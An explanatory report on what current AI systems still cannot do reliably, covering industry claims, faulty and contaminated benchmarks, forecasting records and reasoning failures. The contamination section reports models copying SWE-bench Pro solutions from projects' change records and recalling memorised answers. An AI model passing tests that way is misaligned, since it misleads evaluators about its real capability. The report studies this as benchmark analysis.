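# What current AI systems cannot yet do reliably: measured limits on reasoning, reliability and novel tasks

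## What does it mean to say that AI is limited only by human imagination?

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Alpöge credited Claude, the company's AI system, with much of the last part of the work. Four days later, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI systems from more than one company answer incorrectly when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

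Both results come from large language models, networks that companies train on very large amounts of text and images to produce text or actions in response to what people type. As these systems have improved, people have often said that human imagination is now the only limit on what they can do, meaning that a person needs only a good idea and the system can do the rest. Alpöge's proof fits that description fairly well. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026), Alpöge chose the approach and Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he says he does not yet fully follow. Two organisations that support Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof, certified it within a day, as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But success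 in mathematics may not carry over to other work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raised the possibility that models can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The statement that AI is limited only by human imagination conflates three claims that require different evidence. The strong claim is that current systems can do any task a person can clearly describe. The more modest unused-capability claim is that current systems can do much more than people ask of them. The forecast claim is that systems will soon pass any test people can devise.

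### What the industry's leaders have said

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has returned to the theme several times, but in 2025, at least, he did not hold the strong claim. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of 10 June, Altman (2025) wrote that the industry was building "a brain for the world" and that "we will be limited by good ideas". He added that "the idea guys", people with a business idea and nobody to build it, were about to get their chance. These were predictions, and in the same essay he expected experts to remain "much better than novices" as long as they took up the new tools, which implies that people would need more than ideas. Four months earlier, in *Three Observations*, he had asked readers to imagine a software-writing AI that would need a lot of human supervision and would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others".

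By the autumn of 2026, Altman was describing what AI could already do. In an interview that Axios published on 7 September as *Altman sees revenge of "idea guy"* (2026), he said that with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, "you can start and run a small business effectively", and that would-be founders now have "genius-level employees in every area of expertise". Taken literally, that comes close to the strong claim that a system can do whatever its owner thinks of. His examples are much more modest. One man had used an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to write software for a very small part of one industry and had sold it to 50 customers. Someone else had made a computer game that might amuse a few thousand people. Such projects would once have cost too much to attempt. They show that some kinds of software have become cheap to make, but they fall far short of proving the strong claim. Axios added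 that, in its experience, the tools make a real difference to a very small percentage of people, those who have ideas and are in a position to act on them.

In July 2026, Altman made his most sweeping remark, that OpenAI was "close to creating a genie that can grant any wish", quoted in NDTV Profit's *A Genie That Can Grant Any Wish* (2026). A genie would satisfy the strong claim, but "close to" means that OpenAI did not have one. At a conference of Amazon's cloud business on 1 December 2026, he predicted that people whose ideas would once have taken years and a full team will simply be able to build them, according to PTI's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026). TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quotes the condition he attached, "if you can learn to work with an AI effectively", which means that people would need skill as well as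 an idea.

OpenAI supports the claim that AI has unused capability, which it calls "capability overhang", but its definition of the term varies. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), published on 18 January, defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them at scale. *Ending the Capability Overhang*, an OpenAI report from the same month, defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026), writing as head of the company's programme for governments, applied the term to the gap between those who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. After that month's meeting in Davos, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, similarly described AI's abilities as powerful and the way people use them as relatively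 shallow, as Fortune (2026) reported.

A firm may get little value from AI because nobody there has thought of a good use for it, or because somebody did and the output was too unreliable to keep. Only the first is a lack of imagination. OpenAI says its typical "power user" uses seven times as much "thinking power", meaning computing, as its typical user, but this measures how much people use AI, not what they gain from it. The heise online article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* made a similar objection to the company's country figures, which show that people in Singapore ask ChatGPT for more coding help than people elsewhere, but not that this makes the economy more productive. OpenAI also found that 19 percent of its business users had never tried data analysis, but some of them may have no data to analyse.

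Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, gave the plainest version of the forecast claim at Stanford on 1 March 2024. He was discussing when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, would arrive. He invited his audience to list "every single test that you can possibly imagine" and give the list to the computer industry. In five years, he guessed, "we'll do well on every single one". *Nvidia CEO says AI could pass human tests in five years* (Nellis, 2024) also reports his caveat that AGI might be much further away by other definitions. The host's own account, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (SIEPR, 2024), says he predicted that AI would pass every test a human takes, such as medical licensing exams. That is a narrower prediction, since existing exams are a small part of what people could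 imagine as a test.

Huang has also talked about ideas as a limit, but on the subject of jobs. He told CNN in July 2025, "If the world runs out of ideas, then productivity gains translates to job loss" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Jensen Huang says AI isn’t likely to cause mass layoffs*). The remark is about whether people will find enough new work worth doing, and it would make sense whatever AI could or could not do.

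His statements about AGI are bolder and vaguer. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had been achieved, and explained that he meant an AI able, for example, to start and run a company, according to TVN24's *Przełom na rynku?*. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", this time crediting GPT-6 Astra and giving no definition. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia had sold the chips behind Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had been more careful at Astra's launch three days before Huang's post, saying he thought the company had reached AGI but leaving others to decide for themselves. Huang's commercial interest does not make his statement false, but because the post doesn't define AGI, it can't be checked or used as evidence for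 any of the claims about imagination.

### Some terms, and a folder of receipts

Checking such statements requires a few terms. Suppose an office worker has photographs of forty receipts and wants to know how much she spent on travel.

A model is a trained network that takes an input, here a photograph and a question, and produces text. Before answering, it may write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, such as "this receipt is for a taxi, that one is for lunch, the running total is 212 euros." An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can open each file, enter the amounts in a spreadsheet and add them up. The harness is the software around the model. It determines which instructions and tools the model gets, how much it can keep in memory and when it has to stop. A benchmark for comparing systems at this job might consist of two hundred folders of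 receipts, the correct totals worked out by hand and a fixed scoring rule.

The harness can account for much of a result that people tend to credit to the model alone. On the day Astra launched, the ARC Prize foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like puzzles. The model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in one that relied on OpenAI's own features, The Next Web reported. A claim that Astra can solve these puzzles is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

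The word "can" causes trouble as well. Let the agent go through the same folder ten times. If it gets the total right once, the ability is in there somewhere, but the worker would be foolish to file the claim without adding it up herself. If it is right all ten times she may reasonably stop checking. Researchers keep these cases apart with two measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. Take an agent that has a 90% chance of getting any folder right on any run, with each run independent of the others. Over four attempts:

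- pass@4 = 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999
- pass^4 = 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The same agent looks flawless by one measure but makes a mistake at least once on a third of the folders by the other. Researchers have to measure the gap between the two measures rather than calculate it, because real runs are not independent. For example, the agent may fail on a smudged receipt every time.

An agent's perfect record on ordinary receipts does not show how it will do on an unfamiliar task. For example, the worker's employer might have made up a rule last week that taxi rides of less than three kilometres count as office costs unless it was raining. No training data can contain that rule, so the agent has to apply it from the description alone. Even then the task is only partly new, because the adding up is familiar. It is also easy to misjudge from outside how new a task is. If the two hundred folders and their totals were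 in the training data, which researchers call contamination, a perfect score might reflect memory and reveal little about skill.

### What would count for or against each claim

The strong claim is the easiest to refute because it covers every task. One failure is enough, provided that the task is clearly described, the answer can be checked, and the fault lies with the system. A fair test therefore gives the model the tools it needs, asks clearly, and includes a serious effort to draw out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. The interesting version of the claim concerns work that a person could do at a computer, so a language model's inability to wash dishes is not a useful counterexample. No list of successes can prove the claim. The best support would be a long, determined search for counterexamples that found none. One such search is under way. Google's *We're launching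 Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (2026) invites the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, with a deadline of 15 December.

Whether the coffee mug questions already refute the strong claim depends on what "can do" means. The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested answer 96% to 98% of such questions correctly on a single try, but their scores fall when they have to be right on every repeat and every close variant. Someone who takes "can do" to mean "gets it right at least once in a few attempts" could still hold the strong claim. But saying that AI is limited only by imagination implies that a person can supply the idea and leave the rest to the machine, which requires the machine to be right nearly every time.

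None of this tests the claim that AI has unused capabilities. A system that miscounts mugs may still be able to do many useful jobs that nobody has thought to give it. Researchers could test the claim by keeping the model fixed and changing only what people ask it to do. They could show a randomly chosen half of a workforce uses that had not occurred to them, give the other half no suggestions, and compare the finished work after someone had checked it. Both groups would need the same access, time and budget, because people can leave a capable system unused for reasons other than a lack of ideas. A clear gain from the suggestions would support the claim. It would be weakened if most of the new requests produced work that people had to throw away.

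The forecast can be tested only if it has a date and a pass mark, and "soon" provides neither. Huang's version has a date, March 2029, but doesn't define "do well". A failure today is compatible with his forecast, and Google says that leading models have made significant progress on its elementary questions within six months, so failures on questions like the one about the mugs may not last. The forecast would be refuted if people set a test before the deadline and systems still failed it when the deadline came. Short of that, scores that stopped rising despite serious effort would be a reason to doubt it.

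The phrase "any test that people can devise" is also ambiguous. Huang described a list of tests that somebody gives to the industry, which then has years to work on it. Systems could pass every test on that list and still fail new ones on the first attempt. A more demanding reading is that people will eventually be unable to write a new test that systems fail on the first attempt. The record of systems passing one old benchmark after another supports the forecast about the list. Evidence for the more demanding reading would have to come from how systems do on a new test in the week it appears, before anyone has had time to train for it.

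## What does a failed benchmark show, and how long do such failures last?

A benchmark score is the share of tasks on which a scoring rule accepted a system's output. A low score shows that the system cannot do the work only if the answer key is right, the task description contains what a solver needs, the harness and computing budget let the system do its best, and the tasks are numerous and typical enough to represent that work. Three audits from 2026 show how often the first two conditions are not met, even in benchmarks that companies cite when they announce new models.

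### Tests that reject right answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older benchmark. Each task is based on a real problem in an open-source project that programmers have since fixed. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Software then runs tests that the model cannot see, and the model's fix must pass all of them.

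Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that o3, one of its older models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults in the tests or the description.

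In most of the faulty tasks, the tests require details that the description leaves out. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests load a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solved the problem correctly but gave the function another name would fail. In other tasks, the tests check for things that nobody asked for. One description covers a single fault in a number theory function, but the tests cover that fault and two more.

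OpenAI audited only tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no system could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best systems had nearly reached it. In that case, most of their remaining failures were due to faulty tests rather than weak programming. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites analyses that put the error rate lower, at 5 to 10%, and notes that 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. Since 87% is more than 84%, models must sometimes pass tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty. Some of those passes may be lucky guesses, and others may be due to contamination, discussed below.

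OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks of the same kind, and then audited that one too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 of them broken. A separate review, in which five engineers looked at each flagged task, found 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* therefore estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. That is a narrower category, since OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so lenient that an incomplete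 fix can pass.

Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems by expert mathematicians, and its Tier 4 contains the hardest. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI released the corrected version on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share as 42%, with 135 of the 350 problems corrected and 12 removed. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, so correct answers to as many as 19 could have been marked wrong.

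Scores rose after errors in FrontierMath were corrected, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, gained about 10 points on Tier 4, reaching 88%. A faulty benchmark can still show which of two models is better even when its scores misstate what they can do.

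### Too little time and too few tasks

Even with a perfect answer key, a low score reflects only what a system did within the test's limits. On FrontierMath, a model may use at most a million tokens, the small pieces of text that it reads and writes. It has to submit an answer when it reaches 660,000, and it scores zero if it submits nothing. It can run calculations in Python, but none may take longer than 30 seconds. The ARC Prize foundation's leaderboard includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The foundation counted any tasks a model left unanswered as wrong, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Such rules make sense for comparing systems at a similar cost, but a failure under them may only mean that the budget was too small. The 37-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the harness matters too.

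The number of tasks sets a limit that no improvement in the harness can remove. Suppose that a system fails every task in a test of n independent tasks, and that its true success rate on tasks of this kind is p. The chance of failing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 60 tasks, the bound is 3/60, or 5%, so a system that fails all 60 may still succeed at up to one such task in twenty. Lowering the bound to 1% would require the system to fail about 300 tasks without a single success.

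A system that succeeds 5% of the time is useless to someone who sends its output straight to a customer. But it can be useful when software can check each result. If the system has a 5% chance on every attempt at a task, sixty independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This is one reason mathematics with automatic proof checking suits these systems. Repeated attempts would not help if the 5% came from a few easy tasks that the system always solves, with no chance on the others.

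The bound also assumes that the tasks are independent and picked at random from the kind of work in question. If sixty tasks all require the agent to open a file format that its harness cannot read, they are closer to one independent task than to sixty. Running one task 64 times, as OpenAI did with o3, gives a good estimate only for that task.

### Scores that are too high

Other errors make systems look better than they are. Contamination was a risk for SWE-bench Verified from the start, because its tasks and their solutions come from public code that many companies use for training. OpenAI noticed the contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had identified as almost impossible. One of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its chain of thought that the setting had been added to the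 software around version 4.1.

To see how far the problem went, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and 15 turns to elicit information about it from GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A second model rated the answers, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the exact change to the code. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this affected their scores.

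Something is wrong with the highest scores on SWE-bench Pro. The best result on the public tasks is 80.3%, but if 27 to 34% of the tasks are broken, a system that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score between 66 and 73%. The best system must therefore have passed a fair number of broken tasks. Lenient tests account for some of these passes, since the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. For the rest, the model would have had to guess, remember or find unstated requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped the benchmark after discovering that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

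A company can also raise its score without cheating by training for a particular kind of test. Epoch AI notes that some people at AI companies work on improving results on SWE-bench Verified. This may teach the model real programming, but also habits that are useful only in short Python tasks with hidden tests. A new test of the same skill can help distinguish the two. When SWE-bench Pro appeared, the best models scored 23.3% on it, compared with over 70% on Verified. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) describes such drops as a regular pattern when a harder benchmark replaces an old one. It points out that the cause may be the new test's greater difficulty or contamination of the old one, and which it is cannot be determined from the scores alone.

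Almost all of FrontierMath's problems are private, which makes contamination less likely. But OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to some of the problems, a conflict of interest that Epoch AI discloses. One reason to doubt that this access explains the high scores of OpenAI's models is that Fable 5, a competitor's model, had already reached 88% on Tier 4 in June.

### How long low scores have lasted

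Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The table gives an earlier, low score and the latest available score for each of seven benchmarks. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult academic questions, and ARC-AGI-2 consists of visual puzzles whose rules the solver must work out from examples. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, and Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

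| Benchmark | Low score | Later score | Time between | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months | The later score is on the corrected set |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | 16 months | The later score is from OpenAI's own table |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text-only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | about 20 months | Not saturated |
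| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks | 23.3% | 80.3% | 8 months | About 30% of tasks broken |
| FrontierMath, original version | 2.0% (late 2024) | 40.7% (end of 2025) | about 12 months | Before the correction |
| OSWorld | 24.5% (late 2024) | 72.6% (end of 2025) | about 12 months | Short, simple tasks |
| Cybench | 35% (late 2024) | 82% (end of 2025) | about 12 months | Competition tasks only |

Errors in the tests cannot explain the largest of these rises. The best system of July 2025 scored 5% on the original Tier 4, which meant it solved two or three problems. Even if it had also solved all 19 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, and had received no credit for them, its real score would have been about 43%. The later score of 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. Most of the difference must therefore be real improvement on problems of this type.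 Humanity's Last Exam has remained difficult for longer, and the best text-only score in September 2026 was still below two-thirds.

The low scores in the second column are less informative than they look, because people who want a benchmark to be useful for more than a few weeks choose tasks that current models fail. Suppose a model can do 95% of the jobs in an office. If someone tries it on 10,000 of them and publishes the 500 it gets wrong as a benchmark, the model's score at launch will be close to zero, and a reader who knows only the score may think the model is useless in an office. Google's appeal for everyday questions that current models still get wrong selects questions in the same way. Its results will show that such questions exist, but not how common they are among the questions people ask.

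This selection effect can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model gets a certain type of task right half the time, and an author tries each task once and keeps only the failures. When somebody runs the same model on those tasks again, it will get about half of them right, so its score will rise from 0 to about 50% without any change to the model. Authors can prevent this by running each task several times before including it.

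Deveci and Ataman collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to present their models up to August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025 itself, and the two researchers conclude that models had already solved nearly all the older benchmarks. But the other ten were from before 2025, and at most 37 benchmarks in the collection were that old, so at least a quarter of the older ones were still below 80%. Some of these may only look unsolved, because companies often stop reporting a benchmark when they move on to another. However, the sample may also underrepresent unsolved benchmarks, because it contains only tests that the companies chose to report, and they may prefer tests on which they are making progress.

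### What the forecasts got right

Forecasters have underestimated these scores more often than they have overestimated them. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other subjects. They included subject experts and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their answers with what happened. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

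The institute's more recent surveys show the same tendency. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33%, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five. A reader commented under the article that the four leading models had previously solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so the experts' forecasts were probably too low, but it is hard to tell from this result by how much.

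In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled humans. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, up from 1.5. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

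People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI examined forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in the field. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were too low for OSWorld (60%, against a result of 72.6%) and Cybench (62%, against 82%), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against a best score of 80.9%). Those who expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

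Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of forecasts that were too high. In October 2025, the median prediction on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that the best score before 2026 would be 51.9%. One commentator had predicted 75%. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that the highest score was 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Forecasters have found it hard to beat predictions that simply extend existing trends. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that did this, although that result covers all subjects, not just AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also used a trend line to predict when AI systems would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own test of predicting events. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave late 2026 as the most likely time, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026, the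 institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the systems had probably done so, which means the trend line may have predicted the score correctly. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects in *Not So Fast* that the human side of the comparison is a single set of forecasts from 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving.

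### What this means for the forecast claim

Huang's deadline of March 2029 is 27 months after December 2026, which is longer than any of the rises in the table took. His forecast looks plausible for tests with clear questions and automatic scoring, and the record suggests that a given low score on such a test will probably not last until then. Some could, since scores on some older benchmarks have stayed low and results on Humanity's Last Exam have fallen short of optimistic forecasts.

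But for each of the difficult tests in that record, somebody could write down exactly what counted as success. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and its post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them early, in August. AI systems had already solved every problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and progress in mathematics as a whole was well ahead of the forecast. It was unclear whether they could organise a child's birthday party, and they clearly could not yet organise a wedding with 100 guests, which the forecast had given a 20% chance by the end of the year. *Hurtling through 2026* estimates that the milestones overall were arriving 30 to 50% faster than predicted, but adds that they were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are also easier for AI.

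This second selection effect works in the opposite direction from the first. Looking for failures makes current systems seem weaker than they are, while requiring an automatic score excludes much of the work they find hardest. Someone could test an agent on planning a wedding by giving it a budget and a guest list and checking whether all the guests are fed. But a company cannot hold thousands of weddings to train on, so there is less reason to expect progress as fast as that on FrontierMath.

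Low scores at launch count against the stronger reading of the forecast, that systems would pass even brand-new tests at the first attempt. This is true even when a benchmark was selected for failures, because finding enough of them to fill it shows that they still exist. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues could still build such a benchmark from pictures of coffee mugs, though the best models scored low only when they were required to give the right answer every time.

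## Where does step-by-step reasoning still break down?

Part of the recent rise in scores comes from reasoning models, which companies train to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models still make mistakes in their reasoning, and some critics think the mistakes reveal a limit that more training will not remove. Whether the critics are right depends partly on how the written steps affect a model's answers.

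### Why writing out the steps helps

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers of calculation and then produces one token. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so a long problem can need more layers than the model has. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input for the next token, with all its layers available again.

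Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps pairs of cups 1,000 times and announces each swap. Anyone who notes the ball's position after every swap can easily find it. A model that has to name the final cup straight away must combine all 1,000 swaps within its fixed number of layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a transformer gains from writing, depending on how much it writes. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols one step at a time. For an input of n tokens, their main result is:

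- TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

The middle term, CoT(t(n)), is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve after writing t(n) tokens. It includes every problem that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps, so one written token can simulate one step of the machine. It excludes any problem for which a Turing machine needs more than about t(n) + log n symbols of memory.

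| Tokens written before the answer | With an input of 1,000 tokens | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that suit a circuit of fixed depth |
| About log n | About 10 | Hardly more than with none |
| About n | About 1,000 | The cup game, and any other process with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | About 1,000,000 | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
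| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Every problem that a computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

The limits on a transformer that writes no intermediate steps rest on unproven conjectures that most computer scientists believe. The gains from writing steps apply to an idealised transformer, whose numbers become more precise as the text gets longer and which gives equal weight to the earlier tokens it selects and none to the rest. Real models differ on both points, although Li and colleagues later obtained a similar result with fixed precision, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview from August, confirms that essentially all known results place transformers without written steps in the same narrow complexity class, and that with unlimited writing they can simulate any Turing machine.

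The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. But when a model has plenty of room to write and still gets a feasible calculation wrong, the theorem implies that a lack of layers cannot be the whole explanation. The model may have learned a poor method, made a mistake while carrying out a good one, or stopped too early.

### Combining many steps

Merrill and Sabharwal report that in 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues found GPT-4 did worse on problems with longer chains of steps, each needing the result of the one before. In the multiplication 347 × 586 = 203,342, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6, while the hundreds digit depends on three products (3 × 6, 4 × 8 and 7 × 5) and on what carries over from the columns to the right.

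*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a review of research on the subject, cites studies in which models multiplied less accurately as the numbers got longer and had particular trouble with the middle digits. It also cites a finding that models could get the first digit of an answer but not the last, even though the last is the easiest to find with the method taught in school. The first digit is easy to estimate by rounding, so those models were probably estimating rather than multiplying. Other studies in the review found that models could solve two mathematics problems separately but not a single problem that combined them.

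More recent models can combine more steps, even without writing them down. *Think Fast* (June 2026) tested models that had to answer without any chain of thought. One test required chains of lookups, or hops, such as the three needed to find the birthplace of the mother of a song's composer. The best models reliably managed five or six hops. Song and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that found systematic failures with only two, but the comparison is rough because the tests were different.

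The same experiments included prompts that repeated the question, which gives a model more text to process but no chance to write down a result. On a test of causal reasoning, 50 repeats raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 23.7% to about 44%, made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's, and lowered the older Claude Opus 4.1's by 8.5 points. How much a model can work out without writing down its steps therefore seems to depend on its training as well as its number of layers.

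Six hops is still far fewer than the 1,000 swaps in the cup game. In ordinary use, a model can write out the steps or run a program, so the limit matters mainly when a developer turns off the chain of thought to save time and money, or when the model answers too quickly on its own.

### When one of the steps is wrong

A model that relies on written steps can also be misled by them, because later steps may build on an earlier mistake. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) measured this effect by planting errors in partial solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics questions. They gave each of 13 models the first few steps of a solution and asked it to finish, once with correct steps and once with altered ones. They used 100 problems for each type of alteration.

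In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, a friend gives him three times as many, and he then gives half of the total away. The correct working is 42 + 14 = 56, then half of 56, which leaves him with 28. Aravindan and Kejriwal changed the 56 to 54, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, halved it and answered 27. In another problem, they changed 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89. Google's Gemini 3 Flash redid the subtraction, called the 89 a typo and got the right answer.

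The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the models each got right, first with correct steps and then with altered ones. In the units test, the steps switched units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds.

| Model | Wrong calculation | Changed units |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 → 22 | 83 → 50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 → 73 | 97 → 77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 → 92 | 99 → 91 |
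| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 → 98 | 99 → 96 |

Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that models cannot reliably detect or correct arithmetic errors in their working. That is clearly true of the small models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. GPT-5.2 got eight of the 100 problems wrong, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4 to 15%. The results for units are harder to interpret because some questions, such as "How long will it take?", do not specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds could count as wrong.

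Other kinds of interference did little harm to the larger models. GPT-5.2 scored 98% whether or not it was given a false claim about what the problem's author believed, and whether or not some of the steps were missing. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, wrote out the missing steps itself.

These problems took only 3 to 10 steps to solve, and the original question remained in view, so a model could always recalculate. Noticing a planted error in a sum is also easier than noticing one's own bad decision from 50 pages earlier. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so the best systems of late 2026 may fail less often, but failure rates could well be higher on longer chains of reasoning.

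### Changing the names and numbers

Someone could also change the question instead of the working. They could replace Mark with Priya, raise the number of buttons from 14 to 22, or add that five of the buttons are blue. The name and colour don't affect the answer, and the new number changes only the arithmetic. A model that solves the original but not these variants probably relied on familiar wording, perhaps because it had seen the original in training.

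*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) applied this idea to school mathematics problems. According to Aravindan and Kejriwal, models that had solved the original problems failed on some altered versions. The result became standard evidence that language models match patterns rather than reason, and Song and colleagues still cited it in February 2026. But the models tested are now more than two years old, and their scores can't be assumed to hold for current models.

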